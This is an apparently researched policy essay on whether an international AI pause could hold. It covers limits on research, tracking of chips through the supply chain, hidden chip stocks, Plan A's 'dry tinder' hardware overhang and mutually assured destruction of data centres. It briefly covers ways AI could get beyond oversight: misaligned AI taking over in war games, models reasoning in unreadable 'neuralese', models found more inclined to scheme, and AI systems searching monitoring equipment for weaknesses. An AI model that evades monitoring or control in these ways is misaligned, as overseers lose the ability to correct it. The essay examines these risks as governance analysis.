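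The small amount of hardware used is as worrying for a research ban as the score. Every experiment ran on one H100, a sixteenth of what the MIRI draft leaves uninspected. Running the models also takes chips, but not many. According to Peter Barnett, the largest open models, whose files anyone can download, take up about one terabyte each. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they could just hold one of these models, with little room left for experiments.

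The tasks were easier than real frontier research because each had a clear score that was quick to compute, and the models didn't have to choose which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure. Models also seem to be poor judges of which research is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

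Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none contained a major component that was new to the research literature. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the result may reflect the 40-hour tasks more than the limits of AI. Still, it suggests that today's models could sustain the steady progress that worries Scher and colleagues, while new paradigms would probably have to come from people.

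If a halt worked, AI systems that do research would not get much better, because developers could no longer train stronger ones. Anyone who cheated would have only the systems that existed when the halt began, so the start date matters a great deal. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, starting the halt a year later would leave cheats with systems 16 times as efficient.

Companies that run their models themselves could look for users doing banned research, much as some already look for users who want help with biological weapons. They can't do this for a model that people have downloaded. In that case, governments would have to monitor clusters much smaller than 16 chips, or accept that some research would continue and plan for a shorter pause.

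## Can control of the chip supply chain and large data centres hold?

Every design for a lasting pause needs governments to know where the world's AI chips are. Critics expect this to require control of computing everywhere, while supporters think it requires control of only a few companies, because so few can make the chips.

### Who can make an AI chip

A factory makes an AI chip by printing its design onto silicon with a lithography machine, which works like a very precise projector. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

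| Stage | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, followed at a distance by Samsung, Intel and SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and a few others | United States, China |
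| Large data centres | Big cloud and internet companies | Mostly United States |

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). China has its own chip designers and factories, but export controls keep out ASML's EUV machines, and China's AI industry still relies on imported equipment and memory.

Ownership of finished chips is less concentrated, but a few companies still hold a large share. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the biggest American cloud companies.

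For new chips, five governments therefore matter most: those of the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. If they cooperate, no other state can get newly made advanced chips. Leicht's warning that a single holdout could derail a treaty applies much more to these five than to the rest of the world. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of Plan A, thinks controlling new chips would be easy. He points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the companies and factories are all in the United States, China or states that depend heavily on one of them. "Easy" seems too strong because several of those states would give up sales in their most valuable industry, but a treaty would need their consent to controls at only a few sites.

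High-bandwidth memory is a weaker chokepoint than the table suggests. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that some newer designs rely on memory built into the processor, so inspectors who counted memory stacks would miss them. Inspectors would still catch these chips by counting processors at the factory. A design that worked well on older production lines would be a bigger problem, because inspectors would have more factories to watch.

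Peter Barnett thinks a wholly new way of making AI chips without today's enormous factories is unlikely in the near term. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett also thinks governments could track new production much more easily than they could find chips that companies have already sold.

### Following the chips

Tracking of new chips would start at the factory, where inspectors would count them. The maker could ship them only to licensed buyers, who would have to install them in a data centre open to inspection and ask permission before reselling them. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections.

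Some of the controls already exist. In January 2026 the Trump administration set conditions for selling certain AI chips to China. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are, and show that those customers verify their own customers. They must also certify that the sites receiving the chips are physically secure, and let an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

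Inspectors could also verify the location of future chips remotely. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to answer messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer would show that the chip is near the server. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it in a device elsewhere. Barnett adds that the mechanism must always be on, since inspectors couldn't verify a chip's location if its owner had disabled it.

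To track chips already in use, inspectors would first compare the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC with what owners declared and what inspectors found at large sites, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The two sides would then move the chips to licensed data centres that each could audit. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing is in data centres large enough to declare, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Verification equipment might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to get ready.

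A state that expects a ban might stockpile chips. Military sites may be the hardest to check, since states may refuse to let inspectors in. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other despite deep mistrust. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records might settle some doubts without a visit.

### The "Compute Pause Button"

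*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines these controls into a system called the Compute Pause Button. It would stop training runs above a set limit by denying developers the computing they need.

Some controls would be built into the chips. A chip could stop after a fixed number of operations, or need a new licence to continue. It could also be restricted to running approved models, or to connecting with a fixed set of other chips so that nobody could build it into a larger cluster. A worldwide register, identity checks on buyers, monitoring of key materials and a record of each chip's owners would make the hardware traceable. Export controls and production limits would determine how many chips reach the market and who may buy them.

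Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to income tax. A tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax before they pay wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. For chips, governments would limit production and use. Licences and hardware locks would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would later examine supply chains and records of use.

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the system to collapse if any of the hardware controls, the tracing or the legal rules is missing. Having all three in place would be hard, because they also concede that some of the hardware controls aren't ready to use. Locks designed into new chips wouldn't affect the millions already sold. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that would restrict existing data centres to inference.

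The limits need care too. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a ceiling for one training run, and 10²⁰ operations per second as the capacity at which a cluster deserves scrutiny. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would reach the ceiling in

10²⁵ / 10²⁰ = 10⁵ seconds ≈ 28 hours

That cluster would contain roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 would escape scrutiny and still reach the ceiling in under four months. Inspectors would have to watch clusters at least a hundred times smaller than the capacity figure suggests to enforce the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest keeping up with better methods by lowering the ceiling whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computing.

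### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, its proposal for a joint US–Chinese slowdown, the two governments would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly because sellers have customer records and large data centres are hard to hide.

The project also estimated how much of the world's AI computing a well-run Chinese effort could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumed that the effort began a year before the deal and that the United States carried out its side of the plan competently. The central estimate was about 0.5 percent, with an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The 1.5 percent left over from the first estimate is close to the pessimistic end of this range.

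These forecasts come from people who favour the agreement, which doesn't exist. Past smuggling gives a rough check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s had entered China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share forecast to be lost under Plan A.

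Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China, measured in H100-equivalents. The first started from the nearly 300,000 allegedly diverted, according to indictments and press reports, and rose to about 530,000 after allowing for false allegations and undetected cases. The second used evidence about sellers inside China and gave about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling.

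Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, however. Reselling them is legal within China, and companies presumably bought most of them for ordinary commercial use. The Chinese government could declare them under an agreement, and American inspectors could then visit them. If China chose not to declare them, inspectors relying on sales records alone would probably miss more than 1.5 percent of the stock.

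Barnett argues that even a small share of untracked chips could undermine a pause if there were enough of them for a major training run. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were comparable to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American developer, at the time. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, compared with some 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The same smuggled chips would then make up only 0.3 percent of the total, but they could still do as much computation.

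| Share hidden | Chips hidden out of 20 million | Chips hidden out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600,000 | 6 million |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Hiding half a percent of the computing stock in 2029 would conceal more than hiding 3 percent at the end of 2025. As the stock grows tenfold, tracking has to cut the hidden share to a tenth to keep the hidden amount constant. This favours an early agreement, or at least an early start on tracking.

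A hidden stock is useful for a large training run only if its owner can make the chips work together. At the per-chip speed used earlier for 16 H100s, a tenth of the smuggled total, or 66,000 chips, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days, which is on the scale of the largest runs of 2025. But the owner would need to gather those chips at a site with fast connections and a large supply of power, and that site would be much easier to notice than the individual chips.

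### Phones, home computers and scattered chips

None of these controls cover consumer devices. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. A simple count of operations gives a much lower figure. If one H100 equals 3 to 10 consumer PCs, a job for 100,000 H100s needs at most a million PCs. But most phones are far weaker than PCs, and devices linked over ordinary internet connections spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Alexander argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly recruit 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices, which seems right.

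Scattered AI chips are a more realistic worry. The largest successful decentralised training run had reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale by 2026, according to Alexander, and it used AI chips in different places, not consumer devices. That leaves a thousandfold gap. During a pause, though, the frontier would stand still while methods improved. At threefold a year, a run of the same size would match the frozen frontier after

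ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

It would take less time if decentralised runs also grew. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on training over slow connections, and Barnett lists this as one of the main ways a compute limit could fail. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones, which would mean inspecting more owners. They could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious data traffic, though Barnett doubts this would catch a competent adversary.

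Better methods would weaken the protection against consumer hardware as well. If training a model takes 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices today, the same model would take about 0.1 percent after four years of threefold yearly progress, which is still millions of machines. Plan A would also consider intervening if the world's consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. It suggests a tradable limit on production or, preferably, new consumer chips that can't train AI. A pause of a few years doesn't need to restrict personal computers.

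### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett's paper describes 15 developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could undo each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production | |
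| Limits on training | | Training spreads across small sites; research restrictions fail | Methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less computing |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer builds one or releases it; an AI system runs without human control |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts | |

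Nearly everything in the last column involves information that people can copy. A government that can seize chips still can't make researchers forget a training method. It also can't prove to a rival that it has deleted a model, because training leaves many copies on different chips and someone could have made another.

Control of hardware chokepoints is therefore much better at preventing the development of a dangerous model than at containing one that already exists. Once such a model had escaped, inspectors would have to find every cluster able to run it, even those of only a few chips.

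Barnett doesn't think anyone can say when the window will close, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. The paper therefore recommends steps that would be useful later and cost relatively little now:

- Governments should look for existing stocks of chips and require new ones to report their location.
- Chipmakers should sell fewer chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing from cloud companies instead.
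- Export controls should keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.
- Public money or regulation should speed up work on devices that can tell training from inference.
- Developers should have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware.
- The United States and China should begin exchanging information about their large data centres and their AI capabilities.

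Export controls on finished chips can make the chips harder to track. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise in smuggling in 2025 to tighter controls, which gave buyers more reason to obtain chips illegally. Controls on equipment keep production in a few places, but poorly enforced controls on chips leave some of them out of official records. Kokotajlo's list of useful policies includes either enforcing the export controls or repealing them.

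### How many years this buys

To become dangerous, a covert project needs enough chips for one large training run and for the many experiments it takes to find out how to build the model. Apparently one of Plan A's authors, commenting under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, expects such a project to have about one-thirtieth of the computing that the leading laboratories had before the deal. Alexander reports that the project would need more than a decade to cause an explosion in AI capabilities.

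A rough calculation shows what that decade depends on. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and the covert project learns of every improvement at once. It makes up for a 30-fold shortage of chips in

ln 30 / ln 3 ≈ 3.1 years

The project would take longer if it had to find every improvement alone. The AI Futures Project judges that ten times the computing gives 2.5 times the research effort. If so, a project with a thirtieth of the computing takes about 3.9 times as long to do the same research, and needs 12 years to catch up. The table applies the same calculation to other hidden stocks of chips, assuming that 500,000 chips are a thirtieth of what a leading laboratory has in 2029.

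| Hidden chips | Shortage against a leading laboratory | Time to catch up with everyone's methods | Time to catch up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 2.5× | 10 months | 14 months |
| 1 million | 15× | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| 500,000 | 30× | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100,000 | 150× | 4.5 years | 34 years |

Catching up here means matching the effective compute that a leading laboratory had when the deal began, so building a more dangerous system would take longer. A project that needed 12 years would also have to keep its chips working throughout without buying new ones. But the times would be about half as long if methods improved tenfold a year, and AI systems that do research could shorten them further.

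If a million chips were missing, control of the supply chain and large data centres could support a pause of about two years, even if research stayed open. A five-year pause would require research to slow down, or its methods to be hard for a covert project to obtain. If 6 million chips were missing, a pause would be unsafe after about a year. All of this assumes that nobody already has a dangerous model to copy.

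Opinions about longer periods vary widely. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that presents Plan A, one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing would often buy 15 to 30 years without a ban on research. Another thought researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control of data centres useless. The table can't show which view is right, because it is based on steady progress and leaves out the chance of such a leap.

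Plan A treats politics as a greater risk than hidden chips. The comment that gave the 30-fold shortage also gives a chance of around 10 percent that a covert project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040, and about 50 percent that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

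## Can computing keep growing during a slowdown without making its collapse more dangerous?

Most designs for a pause restrict chips, or at least limit how developers may use them. "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published on July 9, 2026, lets AI computing grow faster than it does today and slows algorithmic progress instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up as a call to "slow everything down", which omits the faster growth in computing, the plan's most disputed feature.

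Plan A presents its recommendation as a story about the near future. It forecasts superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervenes. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and halt frontier development while they find each other's chips and secure their data centres. Development resumes in January 2030 at sites that both can inspect. The two governments then jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. They hold it there for several years while these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

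AI companies have to publish their research, including training code and live records of what runs in their research clusters. They keep their finished models, some data and their customers' conversations private. A consortium of governments decides which of the published methods are too dangerous to use.

Meanwhile, the stock of AI computing grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, compared with 2.5-fold in recent years, and then 1.3- to 2-fold a year. It reaches more than 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033 and about 10,000 times that level by 2040.

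### Why the authors prefer chips to ideas

The more legal AI improves through extra chips instead of new methods, the less covert projects can copy, because governments can guard a data centre but a covert project can copy a published method at once. One of the plan's authors guesses that about 38 percent of all progress would reach covert projects if companies published their research in full. If the legal stock of chips grows 100-fold while a covert project can't buy new ones, the project's share of the world's computing falls to a hundredth of what it was.

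Extra chips also let developers use safer methods that need more computing. Today's leading models reason in written text, which people and other AI systems can check for signs of trouble. Developers may soon find it more efficient to let models reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, known as "neuralese". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a safe method might need ten times the computing of an unsafe one. At fivefold growth a year, new chips would supply that much computing in about 17 months. With no new chips, Kokotajlo says, the safe method would slow developers tenfold.

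Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than bigger versions of familiar kinds, because a change in design can break the techniques that keep a model under control. New algorithms are also impossible to undo if things go wrong, unlike data centres, which a government can destroy. Making progress reversible is one of the plan's four founding principles, according to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

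### Dry tinder

The plan deliberately creates a hardware overhang. Its authors call the extra chips "dry tinder" because they would speed up a race if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson raised the problem in comments on a draft and develops it in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*.

Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The deal would halt software progress just before an explosion could begin, while the computing available for one kept growing. Davidson assumes that ten times the computing makes an explosion about five times as fast. By 2033, computing would have grown 100-fold, making an explosion about 25 times as fast (5²). By 2040, it would have grown 10,000-fold, making an explosion about 625 times as fast (5⁴). An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033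 and less than a day in 2040.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* list of questions for further research gives a slightly higher central estimate of sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The results are very sensitive to this number.

| Speed-up from ten times the computing | A one-year explosion takes, in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5× | 15 days | 14 hours |
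| 6× | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8× | 6 days | 2 hours |

When AI systems do the research, ten times the chips can provide ten times the computing for experiments and also run ten times as many researchers. The project estimates that the extra computing for experiments would multiply research effort by 2.5, and its estimate for labour implies that the extra researchers would multiply it by about 1.7. Together they would multiply effort by a little over 4, which is much closer to the fivefold figure than 2.5 is.

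Even so, the 2040 column is hard to believe. A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, extra computing lets developers run more experiments at once, but each still takes a week. To fit a year of progress into a day, developers would have to get around nearly all such delays at the first attempt. The 2033 column requires much less, and Kokotajlo accepts something close to it. In the interview, Kokotajlo supposed that a laboratory one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, partly because of the extra chips.

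Plan A also builds up algorithmic overhang. Companies would keep publishing methods that the consortium then bans, and anyone who broke the deal could use all of them at once. Safer methods add to the overhang too, since a developer could gain a factor of ten by abandoning one with a tenfold penalty. By the mid-2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough computing for a fast explosion. Davidson fears that this would make the pause unstable, because a government that suspects a rival of secretly starting an explosion has a reason to start first.

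### Data centres within the rival's reach

Under a proposal called "mutually assured compute destruction", each side must be able to destroy the computing that the other has built since the deal, so that both would fall back to roughly what they had before it.

One proposal combines two mechanisms. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, while China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could reach the American sites before the United States could defend them. The American staff would presumably destroy the chips as they left to keep China from seizing them, and the Chinese staff in Canada would do the same.

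The location is meant to keep a crisis from turning into a war. Kokotajlo notes that the conflict could easily escalate if China had to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington. Sites far from the rival would also be easier to defend, so one side might keep its chips, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. Each country would hold an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it owned before the deal, to make destruction bearable.

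*Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* calls the idea a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an earlier proposal for states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It also quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres there, especially if the reason is that Canada is an easy target. Kokotajlo replies that the plan doesn't depend on Canada, and that countries such as Mongolia, which has no AI industry, may want the money and influence. Hosts would gain a good deal of influence because they too could destroy the data centres on their soil.

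### Would the threat work?

The threat fails if nobody notices a violation in time. A state that broke the deal might tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to find weaknesses in it. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from looking for such weaknesses. The state might also copy its new models and methods to another site just before losing its data centres.

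Kokotajlo expects violations to be discovered quickly because companies would publish their research logs as they worked, and rival companies and governments would read them. That should catch a company that breaks the rules or disguises dangerous work as safety research to fool a few auditors, but it protects less well against a state that falsifies the logs. The time available to catch a violation also shrinks as computing grows. At Davidson's rates, a three-day delay in detection in 2033 gives the violator as much progress as 75 days of an explosion at the old speed. In 2040 it would give more than five years' worth, so the explosion would be over.

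Destroying the data centres has to be quick too. The violator could send troops to defend them or secretly disable the shutdown codes beforehand. Davidson proposes keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres. This arrangement becomes complicated once a third power catches up. If Europe had some sites near China and others near the United States, each of those countries could destroy only the sites near it and would have to rely on its rival to destroy the rest.

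Davidson worries most that governments would be able to destroy the data centres but decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here that fear would protect whoever broke the deal. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own.

The proposed reserves add to the problem. Forethought gives these shares of the world's AI computing:

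| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI computing in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Reserves that survive destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The United States has less than twice as much computing as China before destruction and ten times as much afterwards. China would therefore weaken its position in the race that followed if it punished an American violation, while the United States would strengthen its position by punishing a Chinese one. This makes the American threat more believable. A larger Chinese reserve would correct this, but the United States would have to give up part of the lead it had when the deal began. It would already have given up its lead in algorithms, because China could read all the published research. Davidson worries that China would then be well placed to win a race if the deal broke down.

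The economic damage from destruction also grows. A violator could quickly rebuild destroyed data centres if its chip factories and robots survived. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival can also destroy, and by the late 2030s these zones would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get American export controls on its chips removed. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

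Kokotajlo wants the consequences of destroying data centres to be serious enough that no government would do it over a tariff. A government should do it only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to disempower it completely. He concedes that governments might therefore fail to act when a danger is serious but uncertain. Suppose a new American president trusts the latest safety research and lets companies start an intelligence explosion. Other governments think it will probably be fine but aren't sure. They might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres", and the explosion would go ahead with all the extra chips. Kokotajlo still thinks this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

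Davidson's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems, rather than people, decide to bomb the data centres if they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could wreck the economy. Governments would also have to trust AI with this power before they had solved alignment, which is the purpose of the slowdown.

The threat is strongest against a sudden, open break from the deal, such as during a war over Taiwan, when each side already wants to weaken the other. It does nothing if both governments lose interest in the deal and loosen it together, because neither would want to destroy anything.

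Even if both sides carried out the threat, they wouldn't return to where they started, because the reserves would run better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency usually triples each year. If regulators halved that pace, a reserve the size of the 2029 stock would do the work of nine such stocks after four years and 243 after ten.

### What the authors expect

The AI Futures Project gives international slowdowns in general, not only Plan A, a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously declining within ten years. *Introducing Plan A* gives two precedents. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. Russia suspended New START in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The project says that the historical rates of breakdown need more study, and that Plan A would be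 a much bigger agreement than any of these.

If the risk were the same every year, a 50 percent chance over ten years would mean about 7 percent a year, and roughly a one in four chance by 2033. The hundredfold growth in computing would have happened by then.

One of the plan's authors puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal at around 20 percent. This is higher than the 10 percent estimate for a covert project surpassing human experts undetected because it includes cases in which the legal projects have to speed up to stay ahead. The author thinks a breakdown of the deal would turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, but considers a breakdown the bigger danger overall because it is much more likely.

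The author also estimates the chance of a "great future" on three paths:

| Path | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well and as the scenario describes | 95% |
| Ten years under a strict, uniform cap on computing, with no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are personal judgements, and the 95 percent applies only if the plan goes as described. Kokotajlo is less optimistic and gives a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in place. The authors think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A.

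Putting the estimates together gives a rough idea of how much dry tinder matters. Suppose Plan A holds for ten years half the time, and let c be the chance of a great future after a collapse. Then

chance of a great future = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × c

If c is zero, so that every collapse ends badly, the chance of a good outcome is still 47.5 percent, more than twice the 20 percent for no slowdown. For someone who thinks the world has a 90 percent chance of a good outcome without a slowdown, Plan A is worthwhile only if c is above 85 percent, which is implausible if a collapse sets off an explosion lasting two weeks. Davidson similarly argues that extra speed hardly matters if disaster is almost certain, but matters a lot if a shortage of computing would have prevented an explosion altogether.

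The gap between 95 and 50 percent comes from what people do with the time. Under a uniform cap, developers can't use stronger AI for safety research, and regulators can't tell that research from work that makes AI more capable. This went wrong in some of the project's war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly two of the ten or so games that started from a Plan A deal, governments restricted computing without being able to see what it was for, and made little progress on alignment in several years. A new American administration then dropped the restrictions, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. The other Plan A games went better on average than those that began with a race, though some still ended badly. The players had usually encountered the project's ideas in some form, so the games are better evidence of how a plan might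 fail than of how often it would.

### Publishing the wrong algorithm

Plan A can slow algorithmic progress only if regulators recognise dangerous algorithms. Its authors hoped that compulsory publication would help by itself, since companies have less reason to invest in a discovery that competitors can copy at once. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that companies would still benefit from being first. Another commenter said that one author has since agreed that the slowdown must come mostly from regulators.

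One critic in that discussion doubts that they could, and gives a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a training dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Some academics sense that the model has also become smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. The responsible American agency has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias and about a data centre at sea that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. Two months later there are faint signs that models trained this way are more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade several other leaders to undo something everyone already uses. The critic thinks regulation like this could slow progress by half at most, and that the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an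 advantage.

A published breakthrough would be worse than a series of small improvements. The participant who expects researchers to find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware thinks open publication is the surest way to spread such a method. Google researchers published the transformer, and competitors built their products on it. This participant would limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance, just as the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar.

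A third participant replied that secrecy has its own problem. If American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories but told nobody else, both governments would learn of the algorithm, and each could secretly run it. The deal would then hold only if both were too afraid of the result to try. One of Plan A's defenders added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system is safe.

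Most measured gains in efficiency have depended on large computers, which is somewhat reassuring. But Plan A makes any breakthrough more powerful. If researchers in 2033 found a method ten times as efficient, whoever broke the rules could run it on a hundred times as many chips as in 2030. Destroying the data centres afterwards would not remove the algorithm, and if it needed only modest hardware, the reserves would be more than enough to run it.

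### Holding back chips instead

Two rival plans would avoid a buildup of computing that makes a collapse more dangerous. Plan A* keeps much of Plan A's inspection system but limits chips and lets algorithms advance slowly. Plan S shuts down frontier development, and in one version governments also dismantle the industry that makes the chips.

| Plan | Overhang it stores | If it collapses | Main controls |
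|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Very large hardware overhang, plus banned methods | A very fast race, unless both sides destroy their new data centres | Chip tracking, inspection of research, bans on risky methods, data centres abroad |
| Plan A* | Little, since developers use new methods on existing chips | A race at roughly the old speed, gaining pace as new data centres open | A halt to new AI chips, chip tracking, some limits on methods |
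| Plan S, with chips kept | Algorithmic overhang from any research that continues, and hardware overhang if factories keep running | A quick restart | A ban on frontier training, probably with limits on research |
| Plan S, with chip production dismantled | Algorithmic overhang only | Perhaps 10 to 20 years of rebuilding | Destruction of chips and factories, and a long search for hidden chips |

Davidson leans towards a version of Plan A* that would ban new data centres and chip factories. If the deal failed, the race would not begin with years of stored-up chips. Kokotajlo agrees that the deal would collapse more slowly under this version, and calls the plan "a very reasonable alternative".

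Plan A* is also easier to correct. If nobody could make neuralese models safe, governments could allow more chips and use them for safer methods, although that would take a while. Switching from Plan A to Plan A*, by contrast, would mean destroying data centres and factories that people had come to depend on. Davidson therefore recommends starting with software and keeping the hardware option open, without being sure which is safer in the end.

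Plan A* gives up the advantages that led the authors to choose hardware. Almost all progress would come from ideas that a covert project could copy, and the legal stock of chips would no longer pull further ahead of the hidden stock. Davidson suggests improving companies' security and favouring algorithms that need a great deal of computing. Developers could also design software and legal chips to work together, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware. Commenters on Forethought's site objected that progress in software is less predictable. For instance, someone might find a method that learns from far less data, and the American and Chinese governments might never agree on which research is acceptable.

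That last objection applies at least as strongly to Plan A, which depends on regulators to slow algorithms. Under Plan A*, the shortage of chips would cause much of the slowdown, with algorithmic progress falling to perhaps a quarter of normal speed over twelve years in the AI Futures Project's own model. Inspectors would still have to find hidden chips, but they could see whether a factory was running without judging what an algorithm might lead to. The project accepts that limiting computing would answer the dry tinder objection and says it would be easier to enforce than Plan A. The case for Plan A therefore rests on how much safer AI becomes when developers have computing to spare. If avoiding disaster requires a tenfold safety penalty, Plan A* might not leave developers enough computing to absorb it.

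### Shutting down and taking the factories apart

Kokotajlo objects to Plan S mainly because he thinks it wouldn't last, and AI progress would then resume at full speed. A shutdown also stops most of the benefits, such as economic growth and new medicines, that might keep people loyal to an agreement, and it leaves no stronger AI to help with safety research.

A commenter on the launch post proposed a way to make the collapse less worrying. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many of their AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the teams that know how to build them. Rebuilding the industry and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough for governments to revive the agreement. The commenter expects a stock market crash two or three times as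 large as the one Plan A would cause at the start, but argues that governments willing to adopt Plan A might accept this too.

Plan A's defender replied that dismantling the industry would make a covert project more valuable. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips give a state little advantage over legal projects that have vastly more. After a decade of Plan S, there would be no legal projects. If a covert project had improved its algorithms 10- to 100-fold by 2040, it might be only a few years from automating AI research, and perhaps a few more from superintelligence. The defender still called the dismantling version "plausibly as good or better than Plan A".

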